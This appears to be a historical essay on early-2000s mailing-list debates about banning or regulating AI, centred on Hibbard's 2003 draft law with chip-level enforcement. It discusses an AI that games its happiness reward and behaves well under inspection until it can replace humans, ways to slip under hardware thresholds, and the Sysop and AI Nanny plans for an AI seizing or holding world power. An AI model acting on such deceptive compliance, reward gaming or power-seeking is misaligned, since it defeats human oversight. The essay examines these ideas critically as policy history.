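The Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg questioned an assumption behind Leitl's fear, that software would improve in a sudden jump. If chip progress slowed for a while, Sandberg wrote, companies would have a strong incentive to use their hardware better, and the gap might close gradually. Leitl replied that the gap had persisted for four or five decades and that programmers clung to familiar methods. He added that an evolutionary program could improve the way it generated its own variations, which would make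 each round of improvement more effective.

Sandberg was not persuaded, since he had found it very hard to evolve better ways of generating variation and had seen no evidence that a lot of computing power alone produced smarter behaviour. Leitl conceded that a cloud of computers around a star could shuffle random bits forever and solve nothing if it started with the wrong settings. He thought researchers might need several decades of hard work to get past the first barrier.

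Sandberg's doubts are also a problem for Yudkowsky's argument. If better algorithms matter most, better hardware only slowly lowers the intelligence needed to create AI. Delay is then less harmful, and it will take longer before a hacker in a basement can create one. But researchers could still find the algorithms during a ban on large computers, so the doubts weaken any plan to control AI through hardware too.

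Leitl had suggested a similar plan the previous October. He argued that below a certain level of hardware performance, even the best possible program could not exceed human ability, so he saw no need to regulate AI until the field approached a dangerous threshold. After that, he thought, authorities might not stop everyone, but they could reduce the number of places where a catastrophe might start. He admitted that enforcement would be oppressive and would soon do more harm than good if authorities pushed it too far. Brian Atkins asked whether the government would watch every line of code that every hacker typed. Leitl asked in reply how much hardware the average hacker would have in 2020.

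A rule about hardware partly avoids Yudkowsky's objection to regulation, because a court can measure a computer without judging whether its programmers understand Friendliness. But Leitl thought the internet was already powerful enough to be dangerous, so governments would have to secure the network as well as monitor large computers.

### How likely a ban must be to succeed

Yudkowsky used a numerical example to show how fear of existential risk could lead people to choose the more dangerous policy. They might prefer a policy with a 5 per cent chance of avoiding the risk entirely and a 95 per cent chance of leading to a 90 per cent risk, even if the alternative had a fixed risk of 20 per cent. The first policy's total risk is 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5 per cent, more than four times that of the alternative. In his reply to Leitl, he gave the policy that might avoid all risk a 1 per cent chance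 of success and a 60 per cent risk if it failed, for a total risk of 59.4 per cent.

The same comparison works for other figures. Let r0 be the risk without a ban, rf the risk if people attempt a ban and it fails, and q the chance that it succeeds. If success removes the risk entirely, the total risk with a ban is (1 − q) × rf. The ban is worth attempting when this is less than r0, which happens when

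q > 1 − r0/rf.

| Risk without a ban (r0) | Risk if a ban fails (rf) | Chance of success needed (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 78% |
| 20% | 60% | 67% |
| 20% | 25% | 20% |
| 90% | 95% | 5% |

With Yudkowsky's figures of 20 per cent risk without a ban and 90 per cent after a failed one, a ban has to be very likely to succeed. With illustrative risks of 90 and 95 per cent, a chance of slightly more than 5 per cent is enough. A higher risk after failure raises the required chance of success, but because no risk can exceed 100 per cent, that chance can never exceed 1 − r0, where r0 is the risk without a ban. If r0 is 90 per cent, a ban with a 10 per cent chance of success at least breaks even, however much its failure raises the risk.

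A successful ban might still leave some danger, such as a war with nanotechnology or an oppressive world authority. If that remaining risk is rs, the condition becomes q > (rf − r0)/(rf − rs), provided rs is lower than r0. An rs of 10 per cent raises the required q from 78 to 87.5 per cent in Yudkowsky's example, but only from about 5 to 6 per cent in the pessimistic example. If rs is 20 per cent or more, no ban is worth attempting in Yudkowsky's example, even one that is certain to work.

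The argument therefore depends on how risky it is to go ahead without a ban, and the Extropians disagreed about that. Samantha Atkins thought that respect for other minds grows out of intelligence, which would make a superhuman AI fairly safe. John Marlow replied by asking people to rank a bacterium, a cockroach, a toad, a mouse, a dog, a monkey and a human by how much they respected each one. He suggested that the superior mind values the inferior one less as the gap in intelligence widens. Human attitudes to animals are weak evidence about a machine that never evolved, but they show that intelligence alone does not guarantee kindness.

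Yudkowsky had chosen 20 per cent to illustrate a mistake in reasoning, not as his estimate. In his email to McCullagh he said he was acting because his actions gave the greatest available probability of success, not necessarily because he forecast a large one. If he had put the chance of failure at 60 per cent, a ban would never have needed more than a 40 per cent chance of success to be the better choice. Even then, his argument that a ban had practically no chance of success would be enough to reject it whenever its failure would add to the risk. He later came to think proceeding was far more dangerous, and he now calls for an enforced international ban.

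Other members of the list repeated the conclusion without the arithmetic. In June 2002 Michael Roy Ames wrote that relinquishment amounted to suicide, because if the good guys flinched from using AI, the bad guys would seize it, as they probably would anyway. But he conceded another member's point that a successful experiment would very probably blight the Earth. If he believed that about the good guys' experiments too, he had less reason than Yudkowsky to reject a ban that was unlikely to work.

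## Hibbard's proposal for enforced AI regulation (2003)

In 2001 Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could write a law that a court could check and that would also make AI safe. Two years later, Bill Hibbard tried to write one. He wrote software for displaying weather data at the University of Wisconsin's Space Science and Engineering Center and had published a book on safe AI, *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2002). In May 2003 he argued with Yudkowsky and others on SL4 and a second mailing list for AI researchers, and within three weeks he had drafted a law and a plan for enforcing it.

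### Who would choose an AI's values

In the critique that opened the exchange on 9 May, Hibbard predicted that the Singularity would completely change who held power. Rich or powerful people would see this coming and try to protect their positions. Whoever paid for the largest AIs would decide what the machines valued, whatever the researchers wanted. A company would choose profit, and a government would choose political and military power.

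Hibbard thought well-meaning researchers could not prevent this, because wealthy organisations would read their published work, hire them or buy their ideas. Governments might also seize the ideas and forbid publication, as he said they had done with cryptography in the 1970s. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on computers that cost $5 billion, not on the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. He believed that only a strong public movement, acting through elected governments, could force the owners to build AIs that served everyone. He wanted an agency to monitor development and enforce the rules, much as governments already regulated cars, household chemicals and pollution.

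Hibbard also thought SIAI's guidelines would give these organisations a loophole. The guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, so a company could define them to suit itself. Yudkowsky's definition of Friendliness required the AI to separate what all humans share from what differs between individuals. Only a superintelligence that knew most of humanity could do that, and until then its owners would choose the values that guided its learning.

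Yudkowsky replied the next day that his theory was incomplete and that it was alarming not to have the full specification yet. But he saw no conflict over values for politics to settle. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI chosen values could make them fairly represent the whole species, and he found it hard to believe that such a person would pursue something as "small and mean" as profit instead. Anyone without that knowledge would get a machine that did something they hadn't intended, so people who fought over its values would be fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". He feared accidents more than selfishness, especially if huge computers let people create AI without understanding it.

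Yudkowsky's first point is fairly strong, since a company that cannot control an AI cannot make it serve shareholders either. His confidence in the character of those who could control one is much harder to justify. The physicists who built the atomic bomb understood it better than anyone, and they handed it to a government at war. Also, once someone has worked out a method, people who could never have invented it can often use it.

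Yudkowsky listed six assumptions that he thought lay behind Hibbard's politics, and rejected all of them. Hibbard answered on 11 May.

| Assumption that Yudkowsky attributed to Hibbard | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals. | He had never said "short-term". Intelligence includes foreseeing long-term effects. |
| An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory. | Power depends on algorithms too, but powerful organisations will obtain the important ones. |
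| There is no seed AI, hard takeoff or "first" AI, and everyone's AI improves at about the same rate. | He did not know where this came from. His book discussed how to train young AIs and how AIs would evolve. |
| AI morality is an easy problem, and anyone can make an AI that does anything. | He had never said that building safe AI was easy. |
| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. | People expect them to do this for nuclear power. It would not be simple for AI, but without it AI would be unsafe. |
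| Officials can understand the choices that divide developers from society, and settling those conflicts matters more than the developers' greater competence. | AIs built for profit may enrich their owners at everyone else's expense, and AIs built for military victory may kill many people. |

Hibbard's answer to the third item is the least satisfactory, because he did not say how fast he expected an AI to improve. Yudkowsky had made clear that much depended on this speed. He was willing to treat the dispute as ordinary politics if AIs were only programs with large social effects, owned by powerful organisations and unable to improve themselves rapidly.

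### Hibbard's three policies

The AI developer Ben Goertzel raised the same issue on 23 May, in a message that Hibbard quoted three days later. Goertzel wrote that government regulation and careful peer review might be relevant in a soft takeoff, while much of what SIAI said suited a hard one. He expected a "semi-hard takeoff" and did not find that prospect very reassuring.

Hibbard thought the first intelligent machines might be decades away, because no project at the time was making real progress on connecting words to experience. A machine could not reason well about horses, for example, unless it connected the word to the sight, sound, smell and touch of horses. He expected years or even decades more to pass before the Singularity, since an intelligent machine would need long experience to develop good judgement. He thought such a machine would probably not stay secret in an open society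 with many whistleblowers.

Governments therefore had time to choose among three policies:

1. They could prohibit AI, as Joy wanted. Hibbard thought this politically unlikely, because people would not agree on where to stop a technology that kept creating wealth and relieving them of work. He also thought it technically impossible, because outlaws would build AIs anyway as the technology matured.
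2. They could leave AI unregulated, as SIAI and most SL4 members preferred. Hibbard thought the public would not allow this once machines surprised people with their intelligence. If it did happen, he put the probability of unsafe AI close to 1.
3. They could permit AI and regulate it. He called this the best of a set of bad choices.

Hibbard's law about how to build AI had to hold only until a legal project produced a safe superintelligence, whereas a ban must hold for as long as people want to prevent AI. This matters because outlaws could ignore either one, which was his reason for rejecting a ban. He expected a legal project to finish first, because outlaws would have to hide their computers, designers and network connections, while the government might start a project as ambitious as the Manhattan Project. Hibbard noted that the US defence budget was $400 billion and that the world spent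 $3 trillion a year on information technology, and he could imagine a budget on that scale. The Manhattan Project had cost about $20 billion in 2003 dollars.

Some people also objected that officials were too stupid to understand AI. Hibbard replied that the government had employed the scientists of the Manhattan Project, and that designers would have to convince the inspectors. Another objection was that humans could not understand later AIs designed by other AIs, and he replied that safe AIs could check one another's work. Regulation might delay AI and leave people exposed to a nanotechnology attack, but he judged that increase in risk to be smaller than the near-certain disaster from unregulated AI. If the risk is that high, even a law with a small chance of working would be worth trying, but Hibbard did not derive his estimate from anything.

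Hibbard called the possibility that some countries would not regulate AI "a disturbing problem". He hoped the problem would shrink, because dictatorships were gradually disappearing and democracies were learning to cooperate. That trend did not last. From 2006 onward, Freedom House, which rates political rights and civil liberties worldwide, recorded more countries losing ground than gaining it, year after year.

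Hibbard did not want regulation to begin at once. He thought it would be counterproductive while many experiments were under way and nothing was close to real intelligence. The delay would have left SIAI's research unregulated for the time being, but it also made his plan depend on a soft takeoff.

### The draft law of 29 May

Also on 26 May, Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to "name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable" that would make a safe Singularity more likely if a government tried to enforce it. He said no supporter of regulation had yet met this challenge. Hibbard posted his answer on SL4 three days later. He admitted that he had no practical experience of politics or law enforcement, and expected professionals to refine the idea.

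The rule covered any device that could learn and could perform at least N mathematical operations a second. Such a device, Hibbard wrote, "must have 'human happiness' as its only initial reinforcement value". A reinforcement value is whatever a learning machine treats as a reward, so the machine would learn to act in ways that made people happy. He defined the main terms as follows:

- "Learning" means that the system's responses to inputs change over time.
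- "Human happiness" means the output of a program that recognises happiness in faces, voices and body language. Experts on human behaviour would train it with labelled examples, a method called supervised learning.
- N is high enough to permit applications that are not intelligent, but low enough to exclude machines much more intelligent than humans. Hibbard guessed 10^15, citing the opinions of various experts.

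Owners of harmless learning systems above N could apply for exemptions, and inspectors would check how they used the machines. Most weather models did not learn, so the law would not apply to them. Courts would settle disputes with the help of expert witnesses.

The draft was more specific than anything Joy had offered, because an inspector could measure a computer's speed and examine what a program treated as a reward. But its definition of learning was open to dispute. Developers now usually freeze a language model's internal settings after training. A company could claim that the finished product no longer learns, although its replies depend on what a user said earlier in the conversation. The training itself would break Hibbard's rule, because the developer starts by rewarding the model for predicting text.

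Hibbard's law would control only a machine's initial values. He trusted the machine to develop many more through learning, just as a baby's simple liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother.

### How Hibbard would have enforced the law

Hibbard described a strict version of enforcement and a milder one. Under the strict version, only a government project and those with exemptions could develop learning machines above N. Private companies could work for the project as contractors, and several designs could compete within it. The project would attract talented people who might otherwise join outlaws. The national academies of science and engineering would oversee a review of every design.

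Inspectors would look for illegal projects partly through their hardware. Although computer chips were everywhere, few factories could make them. Hibbard took his method from the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, an industry group that designed secure computers. He opposed the group's designs because he feared companies would use them to build copyright protection into every chip. A similar circuit in each powerful chip could detect when the chip was working in a large cluster on a closely connected problem. The chip would then stop unless its owner had an inspection certificate. Alternatively, the government could forbid open sales of powerful chips and supply them only to certified, inspected server centres.

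The police would also recruit informers. Hibbard argued that an ambitious AI project needs many people, some of whom will take bribes or quarrel and turn one another in. If each member had a 2 per cent chance of informing the police in a given year, a group of five would have about a 90 per cent chance of going undetected that year (0.98^5), while a group of a hundred would have about a 13 per cent chance (0.98^100). Informers are most useful against private groups in countries with honest police. Members of the Soviet germ-weapons programme had no police force to turn to, because their own government ran the programme.

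The milder version would also let the government license private projects. Inspectors would work inside the projects' design teams, and the designers would have to prove that their machines obeyed the law. Hibbard also wanted international treaties against military use of learning machines above N. New international bodies modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would coordinate regulation and inspection.

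Hibbard thought enforced regulation would be necessary only until the Singularity, when safe AIs could deal with unsafe ones. His plan ended somewhat like Yudkowsky's Sysop Scenario, with a superintelligence protecting people from rival AIs. But he insisted that an elected government should create it with the public's consent.

### The thresholds in numbers

The chip controls would begin at N/M operations a second, where Hibbard put M at 1,000 or 10,000. With N at 10^15, each freely sold chip would be limited to 10^12 or 10^11 operations a second. A fast personal computer in 2003 performed roughly 10^10, so neither limit would have affected ordinary buyers at first.

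| Machine or limit | Operations a second |
|---|---|
| PlayStation 2 games console (2000) | about 6 × 10^9 |
| Limit per chip if M is 10,000 | 10^11 |
| Limit per chip if M is 1,000 | 10^12 |
| Supercomputer of the kind Hibbard thought likely to produce the first AI | 4 × 10^13 |
| N | 10^15 |
| Nvidia H100 AI chip (2022), with 16-bit numbers | about 9.9 × 10^14 |

Anyone using only freely sold chips would need at least M of them to reach N. A larger M makes an illegal cluster bigger and easier to notice, but it also makes more ordinary chips subject to control. Hibbard put the detection circuit only in chips above the limit, so two thousand chips running just below 10^12 could together reach nearly twice N without containing the circuit. Inspectors would have to notice the purchases or the electricity use, or hear from an informer.

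One of Hibbard's "wild cards" was of this kind. He imagined Saddam Hussein buying a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hiring brilliant designers to build an unsafe AI in Kazakhstan. According to the manufacturer's figures, the consoles would have about six times the power of N, though each was some sixteen times slower than the lower limit. They would make a poor supercomputer because the slow connections between them would leave the processors waiting for data, but a builder with faster connections would avoid this problem.

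Another uncertainty was that Goertzel's project, Novamente, might reach human-level intelligence with only 10^11 operations a second. N would then be 10,000 times too high, and a single permitted chip could run the program. Even if it did not, N was still a guess about the brain's computing power. Moravec had estimated that matching a human brain would take 10^14 operations a second, and Kurzweil had said 2 × 10^16. If Moravec was right, somebody could legally run a seed AI of human ability on a tenth of N, and it might then begin a hard takeoff by improving its own software without any extra hardware.

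Hibbard expected the technology that made chips faster to reach its limit at about 10^12 operations a second, which he thought would be plenty for pictures and sound. By 2008, AMD was selling a graphics card that fast. Gamers kept wanting better pictures, and researchers later found that graphics chips were also very good for training AI.

Nvidia rates one H100 chip at about 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, a format common in AI. A single chip therefore almost reaches N and exceeds Hibbard's limits for free sale by factors of about 1,000 and 10,000. Supercomputer ratings traditionally use 64-bit numbers, which are more precise and slower to process. The H100's rating with 64-bit numbers is at most 67 trillion operations a second, less than a tenth of N. A law based on speed would have to specify the kind of operation, and Hibbard's proposal did not.

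The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its threshold by the total computation used in training, whereas N is a rate. Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. A machine running at N would need 10^25 ÷ 10^15 = 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years, to reach that total. Reaching it in three months would require about 1,300 times N. Hibbard's rule would therefore restrict many small users who fall below the European threshold.

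European developers above the threshold must assess and reduce risks, but the act does not prescribe which values to build into their models. The European Commission can revise the threshold as technology changes. Hibbard tied N to human intelligence, so his guess could be corrected with better knowledge of the brain, but raising N to keep up with improving chips on the market would have defeated its purpose.

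### Happy mannequins

Yudkowsky replied to the draft about an hour and a half after Hibbard sent it. In a passage that Hibbard quoted on 30 May, he wrote that a drug producing euphoria would satisfy the reward rule, as would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy faces. He argued that the AI would appear to work as long as it lacked the power to replace humans, or calculated that it would lose if it tried, so inspectors would find nothing wrong until it was too late.

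This could happen if the recogniser gives each scene a score and the AI tries to maximise the total. The experts can correct only the scores they see. They might check its scores for millions of real people and find them all correct, yet never test it on a microscopic doll that nobody has built. If the doll scores as highly as a happy person, a quintillion dolls would score about 160 million times as much as the 6.3 billion people alive in 2003.

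Later research gave a concrete example of this general worry. In 2014 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched for images that would get high scores from networks trained to recognise photographs. They found images that looked to people like static or abstract patterns, but which the networks labelled as familiar objects with more than 99 per cent confidence. Those networks were far from superintelligent, and the experiment shows only that a system that does well on ordinary examples can still fail when something searches for the highest score.

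Another SL4 member, Durant Schoon, had already suggested that an AI rewarded for human happiness might send tiny robots to drug everyone. Hibbard answered on 16 May that drugs bring happiness only in the short term, and that an intelligent AI would learn this. He gave much the same answer about the mannequins, saying that an intelligent machine would build a model of the world and discover that lasting happiness comes from things like family life, freedom, friends and meaningful work. He wrote that the happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but that he had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

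This shows that an intelligent AI would know the difference between a wife and a doll, but not that it would prefer the wife. Hibbard cares about his wife herself and treats her voice as a signal of how she is, whereas the draft law would reward a machine for the signal. Three days before proposing the law, he had written that "values and intelligence are independent", in reply to people who thought an AI devoted to human happiness could be no more intelligent than a human. If he was right, greater intelligence alone would not correct a mistaken reward.

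Hibbard's reply makes a better point, that Yudkowsky's objection could apply to any reward defined by something a machine can observe. SIAI avoided the problem by leaving its highest goal loosely defined, which Hibbard thought would let dishonest developers interpret it as they pleased. A regulator would face both problems, because a precise rule can specify the wrong thing and a vague one is easy to evade.

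Yudkowsky added that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's architecture. Hibbard answered that banning reinforcement learning would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence. Though Yudkowsky did not mean the ban as a serious proposal, it came close to meeting his own challenge. It is easier to name a design that seems dangerous than to specify a safe one, and a law can ban that design without waiting for a safe alternative.

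### Whether to trust elected governments

Yudkowsky took the draft as evidence of what happens when people rely on politics to solve a technical problem. "There is no divine right of democracy; it does not confer infallibility," he wrote. He thought democracy gave people an illusion of infallibility, and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew.

Samantha Atkins had been harsher about voters on 21 May, writing that most Americans believed in demons, could not find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra. This reminded Hibbard of his arguments with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. He found it ironic that movements claiming to serve humanity had contempt for ordinary people, and warned that such movements always cause misery when they gain power.

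Yudkowsky was right that a majority vote cannot make a faulty design safe, but Hibbard's main argument for democracy was about whose interests an AI would serve. People who cannot do algebra can still object to a machine that enriches its owners at their expense, and voters can demand safety rules for nuclear reactors without writing them. SIAI was also fallible, and the public could not vote it out. Hibbard said everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or SIAI.

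Voters can usually correct a bad law after they see its effects. If Yudkowsky was right about the mannequins, nobody would survive to correct Hibbard's law, so a government would need strong evidence before making a single design compulsory.

### The reward rule and the enforcement scheme

Yudkowsky objected to the reward that the law would make compulsory. His objection is not evidence that Hibbard's methods of enforcement would fail. The government could use the same chip controls, licences and inspectors to enforce a different design rule, require safety tests or stop development above N. Yudkowsky now supports stopping such development, and current treaty drafts also rely on control of advanced chips.

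But effective enforcement would make a mistaken reward rule more dangerous. Every legal AI above N would share the same flaw, and any developer who built a better design would be breaking the law. SIAI's plan would have been illegal because its AI would not start with human happiness as its only value. The milder version of the scheme would let inspectors compare several projects, but all would have to use the same reward.

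Drexler had warned that AI software is intangible, and Leitl had suggested in 2000 that regulation could wait until hardware approached a dangerous level. Hibbard turned Leitl's idea into rules that inspectors could apply, with a numerical threshold, controls at chip factories and a licence. He also correctly guessed that the leading projects would be large. In the 2020s, companies trained their most capable models on tens of thousands of chips in data centres, which are much easier to find than a lone hacker.

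The proposal's weaknesses came mostly from technological change and national borders. Better algorithms could make N too high, and better chips could bring ordinary products under the regulation. Hibbard did not explain how a chip would distinguish forbidden work from a permitted calculation that required as much communication, or what other countries would do if a government refused inspection. He recognised that no plan could cover every contingency and wanted the government to adapt.

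Hibbard's proposal that the government should build the first superintelligence is also in tension with his own warning, on 9 May, that governments would give their AIs political and military aims. His remedy was an aggressive public movement, like the consumer and environmental movements, that would keep control of the government. If that movement lost an election or lost interest, officials would still have the largest AI project and the power to shut down its rivals.

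### Yudkowsky and Hibbard resume the argument in 2006

Hibbard returned to enforcement in May 2006, three days before Yudkowsky was due to speak at the Singularity Summit at Stanford University. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked the organisers to ask him whether SIAI intended to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react. If not, Hibbard wanted to know how anyone would enforce its design without government action. He had identified a real gap in a plan that relied on persuasion.

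The next month they argued about the reward again. Yudkowsky had circulated a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks, which used a passage from a 2001 article by Hibbard as an example of technical failure. In place of the mannequins, the draft described a galaxy filled with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Yudkowsky compared the mistake to a story about a US Army neural network that was supposed to recognise tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

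Hibbard objected on 5 June that he had never proposed using the army's kind of network, and that a superintelligence would not confuse a smiley face with a human. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called Yudkowsky's assumptions contradictory because they described an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too stupid to recognise a face.

Yudkowsky answered on 6 June that an AI is its code, so it does not read the code, decide that the programmers made a mistake and hand it back. It would seem foolish only to people who compared its behaviour with what the programmers had wanted. This removes the contradiction, since a machine can be very good at achieving a goal that its makers chose badly. But it does not establish that any particular recogniser would give a smiley face a high score. Yudkowsky used Hibbard's proposal as his example again in a later essay, *Magical Categories*.

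By then Hibbard had changed the design. In a 2004 paper he proposed that the AI should keep learning what human happiness looks like, guided by people's agreement. On 7 June 2006 he explicitly rejected fixed, "hard-wired" recognition of happiness, though he still wanted long-term human happiness to be the basic reward. Yudkowsky objected that the new version moved the problem to how the AI recognizes agreement, since it might fill space with tiny speakers saying "Yes! Good job!"

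Hibbard asked him to test a stronger version before dismissing the whole approach. In this version, the AI would recognise people as accurately as any human and keep updating that ability as people changed. It would treat a dead person as being as unhappy as possible, so that it would gain nothing by killing unhappy people. It would combine people's happiness in a way that did not reward it for merely creating more people, such as by taking an average. It would also give unhappiness more weight than happiness and model what makes each person happy in the long term.

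These changes would block some of the simplest failures. For example, an AI that used an average could not raise its score just by making more mannequins that were as happy as existing people. But the protection depends on whom the AI counts as a person, and on whether it keeps counting people correctly as it changes itself.

The 2003 draft law defined happiness through supervised learning, a method Hibbard began to abandon in 2004. If a legislature had passed the law promptly, it would have made that design compulsory about a year before Hibbard thought of a safer one. This supports Yudkowsky's fear that official rules might freeze an immature theory. Yudkowsky's own theory was no more settled, since he wrote in the same June exchange that he no longer held the ideas of *Creating Friendly AI*. A law with a clear procedure for revising its technical rules would have suited both men better.

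### Hughes's case for global regulation

James Hughes, a sociologist at Trinity College in Connecticut, reached a similar political conclusion without proposing a design for AI. In *Why democratic transhumanism*, Hughes (2001) told the Extropians list that transhumanists and social democrats both wanted people to develop their abilities as fully as possible. That November, in *The Politics of Transhumanism*, Hughes (2001) attributed the movement's militant libertarianism to the affluent American internet culture it grew out of. He titled another essay that year "Relinquishment or Regulation", after the choice that interested him.

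Hughes's argument to fellow transhumanists was partly tactical. In *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0* (2002), he wrote that a frightened public would support bans unless somebody offered it believable protection, and that transhumanists who rejected all regulation would leave the debate to people who wanted to stop the technologies altogether. He also thought that only governments, not insurers, could deal with catastrophic risks.

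Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, made the case in much more detail. He shared Joy's fears but, like More, thought that governments would never accept a ban and that a ban would hinder work on defences. He thought voluntary codes might gain some time, but he wanted them to be followed by international agencies that could inspect laboratories and impose penalties, from economic sanctions to military force.

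Hughes's account of existing treaties shows how difficult this would be. The United States and Russia had refused to allow inspectors into their nuclear facilities whenever and wherever they asked, and he thought the IAEA had made only slight progress. He wrongly said that the United States withdrew from the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, when it rejected only the draft inspection system. Even so, his main objection to a ban, that governments would not accept it, applies almost as strongly to the agencies he proposed. He admitted that they might sound as quixotic as Joy's plan, but answered that few people had foreseen the collapse of the Soviet Union either.

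The nearest parallel to Hibbard's chip controls in Hughes's chapter was the geneticist George Church's proposal that every machine for making DNA carry an electronic locator and block the production of dangerous microbes. Manufacturers would sell these machines only to approved laboratories and register them with an international authority. Hughes proposed no similar controls for computers. He thought the idea of a "facility" was irrelevant to AI research, so monitors would have to watch the whole global network. He suggested that groups already fighting computer viruses could work with the police and cyberwarfare agencies to look for machines that had begun to act on a will of their own.

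Hughes's kind of monitoring might catch an AI that had already spread across the internet, but by then it could be too late to stop it. Hibbard's controls were meant to find the builders earlier, while they still needed a large cluster of chips. However, Hibbard would have waited for a breakthrough in AI before regulating. Hughes was more cautious and wanted governments to create the agencies before the threats emerged, because an apocalyptic accident would leave no chance to learn from it.

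## Whether the enforcer would be the greater danger (2001–2019)

The agencies that Hughes proposed could have punished a disobedient country with sanctions or armed force, and Hibbard's inspectorate could have shut down any large private AI project. A body with that much power might misuse it. Some opponents of government regulation faced the same problem because they expected a machine to do the enforcing. Yudkowsky argued in *Creating Friendly AI* that Congress could not write a workable AI law, but he also described an enforcer more powerful than any government in history.

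### The Sysop Scenario

A sysop, or system operator, is the person who runs a shared computer. In Yudkowsky's Sysop Scenario, a Friendly AI would have that role for the whole solar system. People could do what they liked with the matter they owned, but if they tried, for example, to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, the attempt would fail, as a program does when it attempts an illegal operation. Yudkowsky imagined offering each of the six billion people then alive an equal share of the solar system. Anyone could remain a biological human on Earth if they preferred. The Sysop would keep an unobtrusive watch there too, in case someone attacked the others or created a mind on a home computer to torment it.

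Yudkowsky developed the idea partly by criticising a novel, Greg Egan's *Diaspora*, in which most people are minds running on computers and live in independent, peaceful communities called polises. He saw no reason to expect this peace, since one aggressor is enough to start a war. He asked what would happen if each new superhuman AI founded a polis with its own idea of Friendliness. If attack is easier than defence, the first aggressor conquers everyone it can reach. If defence is easier, no polis can conquer another, so outsiders could not stop a ruling class from sealing off its polis and torturing trillions of inhabitants.

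Yudkowsky compared the arrival of new AIs to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. He gave no figures, but if each new AI had a 1 per cent chance of being an aggressor, the chance of there being no aggressor would be about 37 per cent after a hundred AIs (0.99^100) and about 0.7 per cent after five hundred (0.99^500).

This calculation assumes that every AI has the same, independent chance of being peaceful, which could be wrong in two ways. The AIs might share a design and so tend to have similar characters. If all of them were exact copies of one program with a 99 per cent chance of being peaceful, five hundred would be as safe as one. Earlier AIs might also make later ones safer, by inspecting them before they were switched on or by spreading better methods. If the first AI had a 1 per cent chance of being an aggressor, and each later AI's chance was a tenth lower than the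 one before, the chance that no aggressor ever appeared would be about 90 per cent, even if the series never ended. A group of peaceful AIs might achieve this together without a single ruler.

Such a group would find a sealed polis harder to deal with. It would have to inspect every community before it was sealed and keep the right to enter afterwards, which would give the group's members, together, most of the Sysop's powers.

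Yudkowsky listed several objections to the scenario:

- No single ruler, human or machine, deserves that much trust.
- If everything depends on one system, one mistake could ruin everything.
- Nobody should impose a single basic moral rule on everyone else, not even this rule.
- People who simply hate Sysops might suffer more under one than the victims of torture would suffer without one.

He replied that all of these were claims of fact, and that if they were true, a Friendly AI would recognise this and leave humanity with several independent civilisations. He saw a Sysop as only a means to good outcomes, and the AI, not the programmers, would judge whether it was the best means.

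Yudkowsky's answer is a reasonable response to the worry about depending on one system, since that worry is about how likely failure is and how much harm it would do. It is weak against the objection to imposing a moral rule, because someone who thinks nobody may rule others without their consent can still object when an AI predicts good results. The answer also relies on the AI to judge fairly whether it should have total power.

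He thought it could, because people fear power from living among humans, who evolved to abuse it, and an AI need not share that tendency. He concluded that a Friendly AI should acquire as much power as it could, as fast as it could, but strictly on the condition that power corrupts only humans. Even if that is true, the AI could still be mistaken about what is good for people, and nobody else would be strong enough to correct a Sysop.

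### The singleton and Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used the general term "singleton" for arrangements of this kind, meaning a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A Sysop would be a singleton, and a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic could be one. Bostrom thought even a moral code could be one if its followers favoured one another so much that everyone else found it worth joining. By this definition, a league of peaceful AIs that acted together closely enough would also be a singleton.

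Bostrom saw coordination as the main benefit of a singleton. A good one could end arms races and stop any state or small group from using a technological lead to harm everyone else. Enforcing a ban on self-improving AI is a similar coordination problem, since each country might want the others to stop while it continued.

Bostrom worried most that a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilisation. When a single country adopts a disastrous economic system, rivals may overtake it, some of its people may emigrate, and foreign inventions may reach those who stay. More successful societies also give reformers an example to follow. A bad singleton would face none of these checks, although a good one might deliberately preserve different societies within it. He thought that intelligent life from Earth would more likely than not form a singleton eventually, and that it might last for ever with good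 enough surveillance and mind control.

Yudkowsky had meanwhile proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition (2004), a new way to choose the values of a very powerful AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and would act where those wishes agreed. Its programmers would not give it a list of values. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to need less agreement to refrain from an action than to take one. He also hoped to give people less reason to fight over who built the AI, since every group's AI would be trying to work out the same thing.

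The plan replaces the programmers' opinions with a prediction of what humanity would want. Nobody would vote, and no ordinary person could check the prediction. If the AI announced that people would want something they now opposed, they could not easily tell whether it was right.

Hibbard also criticised the new theory. His 2003 objection to Friendliness was that the builders would choose an AI's values until it understood humanity, and this objection still applies to the new theory. He thought history showed the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions, and a government or a voter would have to trust the builders' intentions.

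### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, called Yudkowsky's proposals extremely speculative and looked for something that people could build sooner. He suggested an AI that would police the world for a limited time, while humans worked out how to bring about a good Singularity. It would be cleverer than people, perhaps by as much as people are cleverer than apes. It would have access to surveillance systems everywhere and control an enormous number of robots. Its goals would include the following:

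- Avoid changing its own goals, or rapidly changing its own intelligence.
- Prevent the development of technologies that would threaten its work.
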